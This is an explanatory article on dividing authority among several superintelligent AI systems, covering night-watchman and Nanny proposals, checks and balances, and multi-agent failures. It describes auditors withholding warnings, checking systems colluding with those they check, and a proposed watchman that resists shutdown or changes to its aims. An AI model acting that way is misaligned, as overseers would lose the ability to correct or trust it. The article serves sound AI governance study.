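# Dividing authority among several powerful AI systems with separate mandates, and how such divisions can fail

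## What it means to divide authority among AI systems

Dividing authority among AI systems means giving several systems different powers, with none holding all of them. Writers on AI safety discuss this mainly in connection with superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. People could give such a system tasks that armies, regulators, companies and research institutes perform today, but whether one system should perform all of them is an open question. The proposals borrow from constitutional theory, which similarly divides power among a legislature, an executive and courts.

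A system's mandate is the set of tasks and powers it receives and the limits on them. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for, such as a user, a company or a government. Several systems can serve one principal, or each can serve its own. A defensive system's mandate is only to prevent attack, catastrophe or takeover, while a provisioning system produces goods, services, research or advice.

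As of late 2026, AI agents work in large teams with assigned roles. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) lists one framework that arranges up to 1,024 agents in a hierarchy. But divisions of governing authority among superintelligent systems exist only as proposals.

### One system with every power

Dividing authority among AI systems is meant to avoid or soften the concentration of power in a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could each be a singleton.

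Bostrom's main worry is what happens if a singleton turns out badly. When a single state adopts a ruinous policy, other states overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and more successful societies offer a model for reform. None of these correctives operates inside a bad singleton: "All the eggs are in one basket." An engineer would call this a single point of failure. A training flaw in one all-powerful AI system, or successful tampering with it, would affect everything the system controls, and nothing outside it would be strong enough to correct the problem.

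An AI system that holds every power is also something people may fight to control. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay that proposes a superintelligence whose only job is to keep the peace, opens with this danger. If one state or company controls by far the most powerful AI, rivals that have fallen behind may take drastic measures, up to nuclear war, before its advantage becomes decisive. This could happen even if the AI worked as intended and obeyed its controller perfectly.

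Bostrom also acknowledges the advantages of a singleton, which could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. The night-watchman essay also warns that wide access to powerful AI would let small groups commit acts of bioterrorism. Simply spreading power widely is therefore not a solution, and proposals for divided authority try to keep some of a singleton's coordination without making everything depend on a single power.

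Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton could consist of several AI systems with separate mandates that together form the top of the world order, much as three branches form one government. Such an arrangement is safer than a single machine only if its parts can actually stop each other. Otherwise, it still has a single point of failure.

### Three forms of division

Authority can be divided by task. One system might handle defense while another provides for people's needs. The night-watchman essay sketches a variant in which one system guards against biological threats, another blocks the deployment of unsafe AI, and a third negotiates between countries to prevent war.

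Authority can also be divided by stage, so that each decision has to pass through several systems. In the same essay, one system decides what to do to keep the peace, a second checks that the action is within the mandate, and a third carries it out. Ruan and Zhang propose a mixed form in which AI agents write the rules, ordinary software executes them, and humans adjudicate.

Finally, duplication means that rival systems with similar powers watch each other. The essay's example is a Chinese night watchman that oversees the United States and its allies while an American one oversees the rest of the world. This arrangement would suit two governments that cannot agree on a single system they both trust. The essay leaves open what happens if the American system acts to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system acts to stop the American one.

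These arrangements protect against different failures. Under division by task, each system acts alone in its own field, so resistance to a bad decision can come only from outside, and may come late. Division by stage puts the check before the action, but one component that malfunctions or refuses to proceed can halt the whole process. With duplication, if one system is lost, another can do the same work, but each also has enough power to do the full harm. Designers can combine the forms. For example, a defensive system could be separated by task from the systems that provide, and divided internally into parts that propose, check and act.

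### Montesquieu, Madison and a two-part test

The idea that power should check power comes from political thought, above all from Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). Montesquieu held that everyone with power tends to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. Book 11 distinguishes the power to make laws, the power to execute public resolutions and the power to judge crimes and disputes. He warned that a body that both makes and executes the laws can pass tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically, and that if the judge is also the legislator, citizens' lives and liberty are exposed to arbitrary control.

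In the same book, Montesquieu separates the power of resolving, which is the right to ordain something or to amend what others have ordained, from the power of rejecting, or veto, which is only the right to annul a decision. He gives the monarch a veto over legislation so that the legislature cannot strip the executive of its powers, but he thinks liberty would be lost if the monarch also had the power of resolving. This distinction matters for any design with a checking system. A veto is also different from the last word, which is the power to settle finally what a mandate permits. A checking system that can reject a plan has a veto, but it has the last word only if nobody can overrule its reading of the mandate's limits.

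Separate offices on paper are not enough to divide power. Montesquieu observed that Venice had a council to legislate, another body to execute and a third to judge, but drew the magistrates of all three from the same nobility, which made them "almost one and the same power". Forty years later, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), one of the newspaper essays in favour of the new United States Constitution, James Madison conceded that written boundaries between departments are inadequate and looked for a structure that would maintain them. He argued that each department should have a will of its own, and that its members should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and should not depend on the others for their pay.

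Madison thought the great security was to give those who run each department the "constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others". The same two-part test applies to AI systems. If system A is supposed to restrain system B, A needs both the means and a motive to resist B's encroachments.

- Means: can A find out that B is exceeding its mandate, and does A have the power to stop it?
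- Motive: does whatever A pursues give it a reason to use that power, even where silence or cooperation with B would be easier?

An arrangement needs a yes to both. A watchdog without means can only complain, and one without a motive may never bark.

Madison thought it impossible to give each branch of government equal power to defend itself, because the legislature necessarily predominates in a republic. He proposed splitting the legislature into two houses and strengthening the executive. He doubted that an absolute veto would be enough, since the executive might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. AI systems also have unequal power to defend themselves whenever one is more capable than its overseer or controls much more computing power.

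The analogy with human government is weakest on motive. Madison could count on ambition because people in office generally want to keep their powers. An AI system's goals come largely from its training, so its designers have to supply the motive themselves. Copying human ambition would be a dubious way to do this, because a system that seeks power for itself is one of the main things AI safety researchers fear.

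Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes another approach, which he calls AI checks and balances. Developers could train a system solely to find and patch security holes, and reward it more for revealing a hole than for almost anything else it can do. They could also reward an auditing system for showing that another system's highly rated answer is misleading. Karnofsky sees two ways this might fail. The auditor may have picked up unintended aims that it serves best by withholding the most important warnings. Or the two systems may argue at a level that humans cannot follow, like two adults accusing each other of deceit in front of an eight-year-old. In that case, the systems may have both the means and the motive to check each other, but the people overseeing them can no longer tell which one to believe.

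### A net of AIs among other global approaches

Most work in AI safety concerns how to make one particular system safe. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call such methods local, and contrast them with global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. They divide the global solutions into four groups:

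- No AI: a ban, or some other obstacle, keeps advanced general AI from being used.
- One AI: the first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of any others.
- Net of AIs as AI police: many AIs balance each other and can prevent any rogue AI from taking over the world.
- Humans inside AI: humans are augmented or form part of the AI.

Divided authority fits mostly under the net of AIs, from which Turchin and colleagues expect two benefits. The net's combined intelligence would be much higher than that of any single rogue, so it could act somewhat like an immune system against a cancerous cell. And because its members have different final goals, a mistake in specifying one goal would not decide everything, though they acknowledge that some members may have goals that are harmful to humans. They also note that a dangerous AI could act locally and kill everybody quickly, for example with a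 biological virus, which would leave a balance of power little time to work. They reply that many AIs could probably watch each other closely enough to prevent or contain such an act. This reply concerns the means half of the test, and they hope for such surveillance more than they argue for it.

Unlike in the arrangements described above, nobody assigns mandates in the net. It grows out of competition between many laboratories or states, and its members end up with broadly similar powers, so it is closest to duplication. A night watchman made of several subsystems would have a designed division of labour, but towards the outside world it would behave like the "one AI" solution, since it would prevent competing superintelligences from arising. The boundary between the two groups is thus less firm than the list suggests, and Turchin and colleagues themselves describe a well-coordinated net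 as a "Multipolar Singleton".

The paper treats the number of systems as the most important variable. Two superintelligences might settle into something like the Cold War, several dozen might resemble today's nation-states, and thousands or billions, each not far above human level, might have relations like those between people. The paper leaves open the main question of whether a net of AI systems would remain stable, collapse into war or shrink to the dictatorship of a single AI.

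### How several systems can fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most widely used account of what can go wrong among several AI systems. It sorts failures by whether people want the systems to cooperate or compete, and by how far the systems' objectives coincide.

Miscoordination occurs when systems with the same objective produce a bad joint result. In one experiment, two language models had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. One had been trained on the American convention of yielding to the right and the other on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model was competent by its own rules, and neither had anything to gain from blocking the road. The term is also used more loosely for systems whose aims differ slightly,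 when another outcome would have been better for all of them and none was seeking conflict.

Conflict means that systems harm or threaten each other because their aims differ, leaving both worse off. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any outcome between agents with partly different objectives that could be made better for some without being made worse for the others, so overfishing a shared fishery counts too. Systems can come into conflict even when each serves its principal faithfully, because two AI systems that loyally serve governments with opposed interests will have opposed aims.

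Hammond and colleagues define collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, typically at the expense of some other party. It can arise without any instruction to collude. After petrol stations in Germany adopted adaptive pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which Hammond and colleagues read as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. The stations that used the algorithms gained at drivers' expense. Under divided authority, collusion means, more narrowly, cooperation between systems against the interests of those they serve, as when a checking system makes a deal with the system it checks.

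Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at modeling other agents. Conflict and collusion arise because what the systems pursue is at odds with what people want from them. Greater ability may make the results worse, so these two failures are the more serious concern for superintelligent systems.

Correlated failure, in which several systems go wrong together because of a shared cause, must be added as a fourth kind. Hammond and colleagues treat it as a risk factor because their three categories are based on incentives, and systems can share a fault whatever their incentives. They point out that a small number of similar underlying models may come to power many AI agents, which would then have the same biases and security holes. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language-model agents in markets, summarises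 a taxonomy by Bisconti and colleagues. In that taxonomy, correlated failures, including collusion, can arise even at the oversight layer while each system complies with its own local rules.

This kind of failure deserves separate treatment because Madison's test does not catch it. A checking system may have full power and every reason to stop a dangerous plan, yet still approve it because its training left it with the same blind spot as the system that proposed it.

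## One system to keep the peace and others to provide

The simplest division by task gives one system the job of preventing attack and catastrophe and leaves everything else to other systems. Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, describes the defensive system in detail in his July 2025 essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

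Neyman considers a situation in which the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, war looks possible, and people expect to go from making most important decisions themselves to living with a superintelligence within a year or two. He also assumes that researchers have largely solved the alignment problem, so that they can train AI systems to pursue the aims they intend. His essay is therefore about how to use a trustworthy superintelligence, not how to build one.

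### Nozick's minimal state

The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea in political philosophy that Robert Nozick popularized in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he thought the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects people's rights to life, liberty, property and contract. It does not redistribute income, make people moral or protect them from harming themselves.

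Nozick's argument starts from the fact that people lead separate lives. Someone may sensibly accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers the first pain and avoids the second. When a government imposes a loss on one person to benefit another, the first person gets nothing in return. Nozick therefore treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person no matter how much good would result.

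Two problems with the minimal state also apply to an AI version. The introduction to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2023) explains that a state has a monopoly on protection, so people have no recourse if it protects them badly, charges too much or violates their rights itself. Anarchists conclude that there should be no state. Nozick took the problem seriously but tried to rebut them. He also noticed that a state that protects all its citizens appears to redistribute wealth, since some people must pay to protect others. A night-watchman superintelligence would hold its monopoly over the whole world, and somebody would have to pay for it.

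### The watchman's duties

Neyman applies the minimal state to relations between countries. The watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and the release of engineered viruses, and leave individual murders and small disputes to national authorities. He thinks it could usually keep the peace without force. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed, and a rational government would back down. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. The powers that create the watchman might have to supply its first forces and bargain over exceptions. Neyman would regret a clause that allowed China to invade Taiwan, but thinks it might be necessary to get China's agreement.

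The watchman needs surveillance to detect attacks in time to stop them. Neyman wants this surveillance to be as unintrusive as possible, and expects invasions to be easy to detect and bioterrorism somewhat harder. One commenter on the essay argues that AI inspectors could make broad searches more acceptable because, unlike with human inspectors, operators could wipe their memory of any private matters they came across and keep only their reports on weapons. Another commenter replies that people should by default distrust a promise to search only for bioweapons, and that those in charge will be tempted to use the precedent for other purposes.

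Neyman sees other superintelligences as the biggest threat to the watchman's ability to do its job. The watchman would prevent training runs that might produce one, or audit the resulting system to ensure it would not do anything the watchman would want to stop. Countries will still want more powerful AI, so the watchman would keep improving itself or build stronger successors with the same aims, raising the level of capability it considers safe in others. Everyone else's AI could therefore advance only as fast as the watchman does.

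The watchman would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure its founders agree on in advance. Neyman wants amending or retiring it to be difficult and to require a consensus of the world's major powers. He thinks the rules should not name these powers, because the United States and China may no longer be important in a hundred years. He compares naming them to having an old treaty that still gave the Vatican significant power today. He is unsure how to write the conditions for amendment, which matter a lot because a consensus rule gives every country that counts as a major power a veto.

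Other duties concern decisions that would bind future generations. Neyman imagines a treaty in 1700 in which England gave the other major powers its parts of Canada in exchange for the Milky Way outside Earth. He would consider it illegitimate, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and did not realize how much they were giving away. For the same reasons, if a country today traded resources on Earth for a claim to a large part of space and sent out probes to colonize it, the watchman should stop the probes. It should also prevent AI-enforced dictatorships from becoming permanent and block extortion in negotiations between countries. These duties go beyond those of Nozick's state, which enforces contracts but leaves their terms to the parties.

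### Claimed advantages and variants

Neyman claims that all the major powers could accept some version of the watchman, that it would protect humanity in the short run, and that it would settle almost nothing permanently.

To win broad support, the major powers would first agree on a written list of duties. They would then need to see enough of the training process to verify that the developers used the agreed text and built in no backdoor. Neyman expects that the powers could agree because each would prefer a wide range of compromises to having no watchman. He compares this to the founding of the United States, when the states disagreed about the slave trade and representation but cared more about forming a union. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, since the compromises over slavery ended in civil war about seventy years later.

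The watchman is meant to protect humanity by being by far the most capable AI and keeping that lead, and to avoid lock-in by having a narrow role. For example, countries could later form a world government, and the watchman would not interfere as long as nobody used coercion.

Neyman also suggests weaker versions. If countries refuse to give the watchman overwhelming force, it could prevent war through diplomacy alone. If people do not fully trust AI systems, the powers could instead sign a conventional treaty to build stronger AI gradually and verify each other's training procedures.

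Splitting the watchman into specialized subsystems would limit what each one needs to see and do. A system that looks for engineered viruses, for example, needs access to laboratories but not to missiles. The specialists would still not be equals, because the one that blocks unsafe AI has to be able to stop any other AI system, including the other specialists if they malfunction.

An American and a Chinese watchman that oversee each other might go to war, and they may also do their main job worse than a single watchman would. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin expects a balance between two AI superpowers to work much less effectively than a single guardian, because each side may rush to develop superintelligence to gain an insurmountable advantage. A commenter on Neyman's essay would prefer watchmen with completely separate jurisdictions, with people free to move to whichever one suits them. This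 resembles the anarchists' answer to Nozick, and it gives people some recourse against a bad protector. But the commenter accepts that some watchmen would be lax about AI development, and a dangerous system built in a lax jurisdiction could threaten all the others.

### What replaces war as the last resort

One commenter asks what would happen to bargaining between countries if the watchman made war impossible. Negotiators compare any offer with what they would get if talks failed, which bargaining theorists call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. For countries today, that alternative ultimately includes war. If the watchman bans war, something else has to replace it as the fallback when talks fail.

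Suppose countries A and B both want a resource worth 100. If they fought, A would have a 70% chance of winning, and the war would do 20 worth of damage to each side. A could therefore expect 70 − 20 = 50 from war, and B 30 − 20 = 10. A deal would avoid the 40 in damage, and if they split this saving equally, A would get 70 and B 30. Now suppose a watchman bans war. If countries that fail to agree must share the resource equally, A can insist on only 50. If the resource instead stays with its current holder, and that is B, A may get nothing.

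The commenter thinks that existing property rights without war would probably be a reasonable fallback on Earth, but sees no similar solution for unclaimed resources in space. A power that expects to do worse under the new fallback may oppose the watchman. The founders might then have to settle hard questions of distribution at the start, which Neyman hoped to leave to people with much better advice. Agreement may still be possible, because the gains from avoiding war may be large enough to compensate the losers. But the objection weakens the claim that the watchman would settle almost nothing, because even a system that only keeps the peace influences who gets what.

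Other commenters doubt that the mandate would be acceptable or clear. One thinks that no major nation would give up invasion as a last resort, and that a ban on underhanded tactics makes little sense because most negotiation involves leverage. Another asks whether the watchman should act if China sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a region tries to secede from a state that is committing genocide against its people. Neyman suggests a court-like panel or built-in rules of interpretation for such cases, which raises the question of who would make the final decision.

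Some dangers also involve no attack. A superintelligence could disrupt another country with propaganda, and humans could gradually lose influence as AI systems take over their economic and political roles. The commenter who raises these points notes that enforced peace might help with the gradual loss of influence by reducing the pressure on states to compete economically. Propaganda is harder to prevent because the watchman would have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, and a slight mistake could lock in bad outcomes.

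### Nannies, boundaries and defensive labs

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a similar guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), more than a decade before Neyman. He wanted it to give humanity time to prepare for the Singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve so quickly that the outcome becomes radically uncertain. His journal article *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012) also considers a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

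Goertzel's Nanny would be about as far above humans in general intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would strongly inhibit it from changing them, from rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would block technologies that threaten its work, and within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

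The Nanny would watch and defend people, and it would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water and housing. People would find it hard to resist if it went wrong, because it would help to supply what they need to live. Neyman's watchman has less of this kind of control over people, though it might have just as much force.

Critics doubt that a limited guardian is much easier to make safe than an unlimited one. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems involved in building a superintelligence with reliably good aims. Goertzel had already rejected a stronger claim, that the Nanny would be the harder of the two to build. He thought the especially hard problem was keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically rewrites itself, which his Nanny avoids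 by improving only slowly. They disagree about where most of the difficulty lies. A slow Nanny avoids most of it if it lies in self-improvement, but faces nearly all of it if it lies in giving an AI the right goals in the first place.

Turchin agrees that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back all the control problems. He proposes using narrow AI instead, systems that are good only at particular tasks such as breaking codes or analyzing surveillance data. He thinks the most likely builder is the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, and he calls his solution dangerous but realistic.

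After writing his essay, Neyman learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea, under almost the same name, in 2022. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* collects Dalrymple's statements about it. In August 2022 he called for a "night watchman Singleton" that guarantees its citizens a baseline of security and does nothing more. He argued that "everyone can have their own AI if they want" if and only if the watchman exists, because it will stop these AIs from going to war. He admits that a single failure of the watchman could be fatal.

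Dalrymple wants to define the mandate mathematically. An agent's boundary separates it from its surroundings, as skin does for a person. The watchman would give each citizen a score of zero if their boundary is not violated and a negative score if it is, and would score basic access to natural resources similarly. Its overall score would be the lowest score of any citizen. Nozick would object to this kind of goal. Suppose one citizen is at −10 and another is at 0, and violating the second citizen's boundary would raise the first to −5 and lower the second to −4. The overall score would rise from −10 to −5, so the watchman would have a reason to commit the violation, even though a side constraint would forbid it.

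The boundary approach also suggests how to divide work between the watchman and the provider. A system that guards boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which arises inside a person's boundary, so curing cancer would fall to the provider. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple says that without rules for consent, an overzealous protector might stop a surgeon from cutting through the skin to remove a tumour. The watchman therefore needs to understand enough about the provider's work to recognise when not to interfere. A critic in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* goes further and doubts that any finite list of prohibitions could ensure humanity's survival.

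In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposes spreading the defensive role over a network of research labs in several democracies. The labs' only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs, and they would be independent nonprofits with mostly public funding. An umbrella organization would coordinate them, set safety standards and possibly pool computing power, and the rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. Because the labs would share their progress with each other, a rogue AI that escaped from one of them would face several good AIs at least as capable as itself.

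Bengio also gives a reason why the defender should not be a provider too. An AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, so a company that both defends and sells will be tempted to sacrifice some safety. In his proposal, labs that happen to make a safe and useful discovery, in medicine for example, pass it on to universities or companies to develop. This separation protects the defender's motive, in Madison's sense, because a lab that earns nothing from powerful AI has less reason to overlook its dangers.

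### Many bounded services in place of one general agent

Most of these writers focus on the defensive role. Dalrymple and Bengio mention both roles but say little about the systems that provide. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes those systems in the most detail and also sketches a defensive role.

Drexler argues that advanced AI could consist of many systems that each perform a bounded task, rather than a single agent with broad goals of its own. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services. Together, the systems could do anything a general agent could, because one of the services is developing new services. When no existing system can meet a need, development services interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, and build and test a new system. They then monitor it in use and upgrade it. The new system does not need to be able to redesign itself,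 and its developers can test it thoroughly before anyone relies on it.

An AI service can know a great deal and still have a narrow task. Drexler's example is a translation system, which would benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry. Its task is to turn one text into another, and the task ends when the translation is finished. Drexler sees little reason for such a system to make plans about the future of the world. For larger decisions, AI services would develop several good options, and humans would choose among them at their own pace.

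Drexler does not think this makes AI safe in general, because the same services could help people build dangerous agents or carry out attacks. Since 2019, developers have increasingly built general-purpose models and confined them to particular tasks through instructions and permissions. A service's limits then depend more on what its operator allows than on what the underlying system can do, and the operator can change those limits quickly.

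Drexler therefore adds security services. Before dangerous agents exist, AI systems would play attackers and defenders in simulations that favour the attackers' technology but give the defenders as many resources as they need. People would then deploy defences based on the results, with a generous safety margin. Continuous surveillance would only need to establish the most that untrustworthy actors could physically do, which may require less information than working out their intentions. Drexler believes a world prepared like this could coexist with superintelligent agents that do not share human values. He leaves open how to get there and what kind of law the security services would enforce.

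### What each side needs from the other

A defensive system needs computing power, energy and equipment, most of which other systems produce when work is divided by task. Neyman is unsure how the defensive system should get the resources to improve itself, but suggests it could earn them by taking part in the world economy. It would then be doing some of the other systems' work and might acquire the commercial interests that Bengio wants to keep out of his labs. Public funding avoids this problem but lets the funders weaken the defensive system by cutting its budget, which is the kind of dependence Madison warned against.

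The defender also needs information about other AI projects. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), reliably observing rivals' progress towards superintelligence is harder than proponents of deterrence admit. This kind of deterrence depends on countries watching each other's AI projects, and the defender would likewise have to find hidden ones. Turchin concludes that a defender needs superior information before it can know that it is superior in anything else. A provider can help by opening its laboratories and training records to inspection, but the defender cannot rely entirely on what the provider chooses to disclose.

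The provider in turn needs protection, and clear rules about which research the defender will allow. Bengio wants the defensive labs to keep their methods confidential so that attackers cannot design around them, but this secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a prohibition is justified.

### The defender's shrinking lead

The defender's hardest requirement to meet is staying more capable than the provider. Suppose a single number can represent a system's capability, and the defender starts four times as capable as the provider. The provider's capability doubles every year, while the defender's grows by 50%. After *t* years, the defender is 4 × (1.5/2)^*t*, or 4 × 0.75^*t*, times as capable as the provider.

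| Year | Defender | Provider | Defender's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 8 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 16 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 30.4 | 32 | 0.95 |

The two are equal when 4 × 0.75^*t* = 1, which gives *t* = ln 4 / ln(2/1.5), or about 4.8 years. If the defender must be at least twice as capable as the provider to do its job, it can do so for only 2.4 years. Starting eight times ahead instead of four delays equality by just 2.4 years. Faster growth by the defender helps much more. If it grew by 90% a year and the provider still doubled, the original fourfold lead would last about 27 years.

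The growth rates are invented, and capability is not really one number. A defender may also have advantages that the table leaves out. Drexler thinks security systems could have arbitrarily large advantages in resources, and a defender with enough equipment already in place might succeed against a more capable opponent. If the defender could do its job with half the provider's capability, it would last about 7.2 years in this example. But if the provider keeps growing faster, its lead will eventually exceed any given margin. Turchin thinks an advantage based on narrow AI may last no more than a year.

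If the provider sells its best services to anyone, an attacker can buy capabilities that the defender cannot match, even if the provider itself is not hostile. To keep the peace, the defender therefore has to grow at least as fast as the provider or restrict the provider's growth.

Neyman's watchman improves itself, and its aims could change with each round of improvement. This is the problem that Goertzel wanted to avoid. Someone also has to do the research behind these improvements. In Drexler's model, AI development is one of the services, so a watchman that relied on it would get its upgrades from the systems it has to restrain. A watchman that did its own research would have to become one of the world's leading AI developers, which is a large role for a system with a minimal mandate.

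Bengio's defensive labs can build on published research while keeping their own results secret, so progress by the providers also helps the labs. The labs lose much of this advantage if the leading providers keep their best methods secret too.

Goertzel's Nanny relies mainly on restriction, since it may improve only slowly and has to prevent technologies that threaten it. People can also restrict AI development without creating a defensive AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting the computation used in AI training, tracking AI chips and prohibiting dangerous research. According to the paper, these measures would be technically sufficient if countries adopted them today, but better AI methods could make them less effective, and the political will does not yet exist. Even when restriction works, slowing the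 provider also delays the medicines and other goods it might have produced.

The two systems are not equals, whether the defender grows faster or holds the provider back. The defender can inspect, limit and stop the provider, while the provider has no comparable power over the defender. The provider may be able to withhold resources, but a defender with its own income or a monopoly on force could probably get them anyway. The branches of a constitutional government are supposed to be able to resist one another, but this division by task gives that ability only to the defender.

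A commenter on Neyman's essay asks, "But who night-watches the night-watchman?" The founding powers have the amendment procedure, but it works only if the watchman keeps obeying it. Another commenter points to emergent misalignment, the finding that training an AI model on a narrow task can change its values much more broadly. This commenter expects a watchman to have many values besides keeping the peace, and concludes that countries could not trust it to be politically neutral unless separate systems inside it shared its powers and checked one another.

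## Separate systems to propose, check and carry out decisions

Dividing authority by stage builds checks of this kind into each decision, so that no system can take a decision from proposal to action on its own.

### Drexler's agency architecture

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler explains how an organization could combine many narrow AI services to carry out a large project. He calls the result an agency architecture and divides the work into four jobs:

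- Proposing: generative models compete to produce plans and to criticize them.
- Choosing: people choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to point out problems and explain the options.
- Executing: specialized agents compete to carry out limited steps on time and on budget.
- Overseeing: other specialized systems monitor spending, milestones and legal compliance, and report to people, who can change the plan.

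Suppose a coastal city has $2 billion to spend on flood protection. One planning model proposes a sea wall, another proposes a movable barrier across the harbour mouth, and a third proposes relocating the lowest-lying districts. One critic finds that the wall would push storm water into a neighbouring town. Another finds that the barrier's budget leaves out thirty years of maintenance. Advisory systems explain the corrected costs to the city council, which picks the barrier, sets a budget for each phase and decides in advance what would make it halt construction. One agent then designs the gates, another buys steel and a third schedules contractors, and none of them controls the whole project or its funds. When a monitoring system reports that the foundations have cost 30% more than planned, the council can pay, ask for a redesign or stop.

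Human organizations already work roughly like this and achieve things that no individual could. Drexler thinks this structure makes corrigibility (an AI system's readiness to accept correction) much less puzzling, because any sensible plan includes ways to revise it. If the council changes its mind about the barrier, the agent buying steel gets new instructions.

Drexler thinks people can get reliable answers from individually untrustworthy systems, as long as the systems compete and cannot easily collude. He thinks designers can make collusion difficult by keeping the systems diverse and limiting their communication.

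By Madison's test, this design gives the systems stronger motives to check one another than means to do so. Developers can reward a critic for every real fault it finds, and a planner gains nothing by staying quiet about a rival's mistakes. But only the council can adopt or reject a plan, so criticism works only if the council understands it.

The council also chooses only among the options it receives, so if no planner suggests relocation, the council may never consider it. People may also have too little time to choose. A city can debate a barrier for months, but a cyberattack may require a response within seconds. People would then have to approve general rules in advance and let the executing systems decide on each action, which would give those systems much of the choice.

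Nor does the architecture restrain anyone who declines to use it, so, as Drexler accepts, the world would need defensive systems as well.

### AgentCity's three branches

An agency architecture suits a single organization that sets up all its own systems. AgentCity, the mixed design by Ruan and Zhang, is for AI agents that belong to many people and companies and do business with each other over the internet. Nobody has the authority to set rules for all of these agents or the access to inspect them. The agents together plan the work, carry it out and judge the results, and outsiders can see very little of it. Ruan and Zhang call this a Logic Monopoly.

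In AgentCity, agents make the rules, ordinary software enforces them, and humans judge and punish misconduct. The rules are smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. A smart contract runs exactly as written, and anyone can read one on a public blockchain. People can therefore read the rules an agent has voted for, even if they cannot follow its reasoning.

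The contracts form three tiers, and each has to comply with the tiers above it.

| Tier | Who writes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational contracts | Humans | The economy's mandate, its hard limits, the separation of branches, and the identity and owner of each agent |
| Meta-contracts | Humans | The procedures for legislating, executing and adjudicating |
| Operational contracts | Agents, by vote | Particular tasks, with their budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds |

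Agents cannot change the two upper tiers. Humans also set what Ruan and Zhang call constitutional parameters: how quickly reputations change, how much price counts in a bid, how much money an agent must put at risk, how many agents must take part in a vote, and what triggers a freeze. Agents set operational parameters, such as budgets and deadlines. This division is meant to let agents decide what work gets done but not how others evaluate them. The separation is incomplete, because the quality threshold for a task is both an operational parameter and a standard of evaluation.

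Access controls in the contracts limit what each branch can see. Legislators see how past work performed but not the internal state of work in progress. Those who carry out a task see the terms of the contract but not the debate that produced it. The human adjudicators see the audit trail and the voting record but cannot give orders to the other two branches.

### One task from vote to verdict

An agent that wants the economy to take on a project proposes how to break it into tasks, and needs at least five sponsors. A system-provided agent publishes performance data, and the agents take a straw poll, then debate for up to three rounds in random order. Each agent casts one vote ranking all the options, and at least 60% of agents must take part. Under Copeland's method, the option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins. Software then checks whether the winning proposal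 stays within budget, whether agents with the right capabilities exist, whether the proposal respects the separation of branches, and whether its tasks depend on each other in a consistent way. If it passes, another system-provided agent fills in a contract template, and a program compares each parameter of the finished contract with the approved proposal.

Ruan and Zhang write that this makes unconstitutional legislation impossible, but that is true only of the four things the software checks. A harmful project that is affordable, feasible and properly organized would pass.

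Agents then bid for the work. By default, the score for a bid is

0.6 × reputation × capability match + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget).

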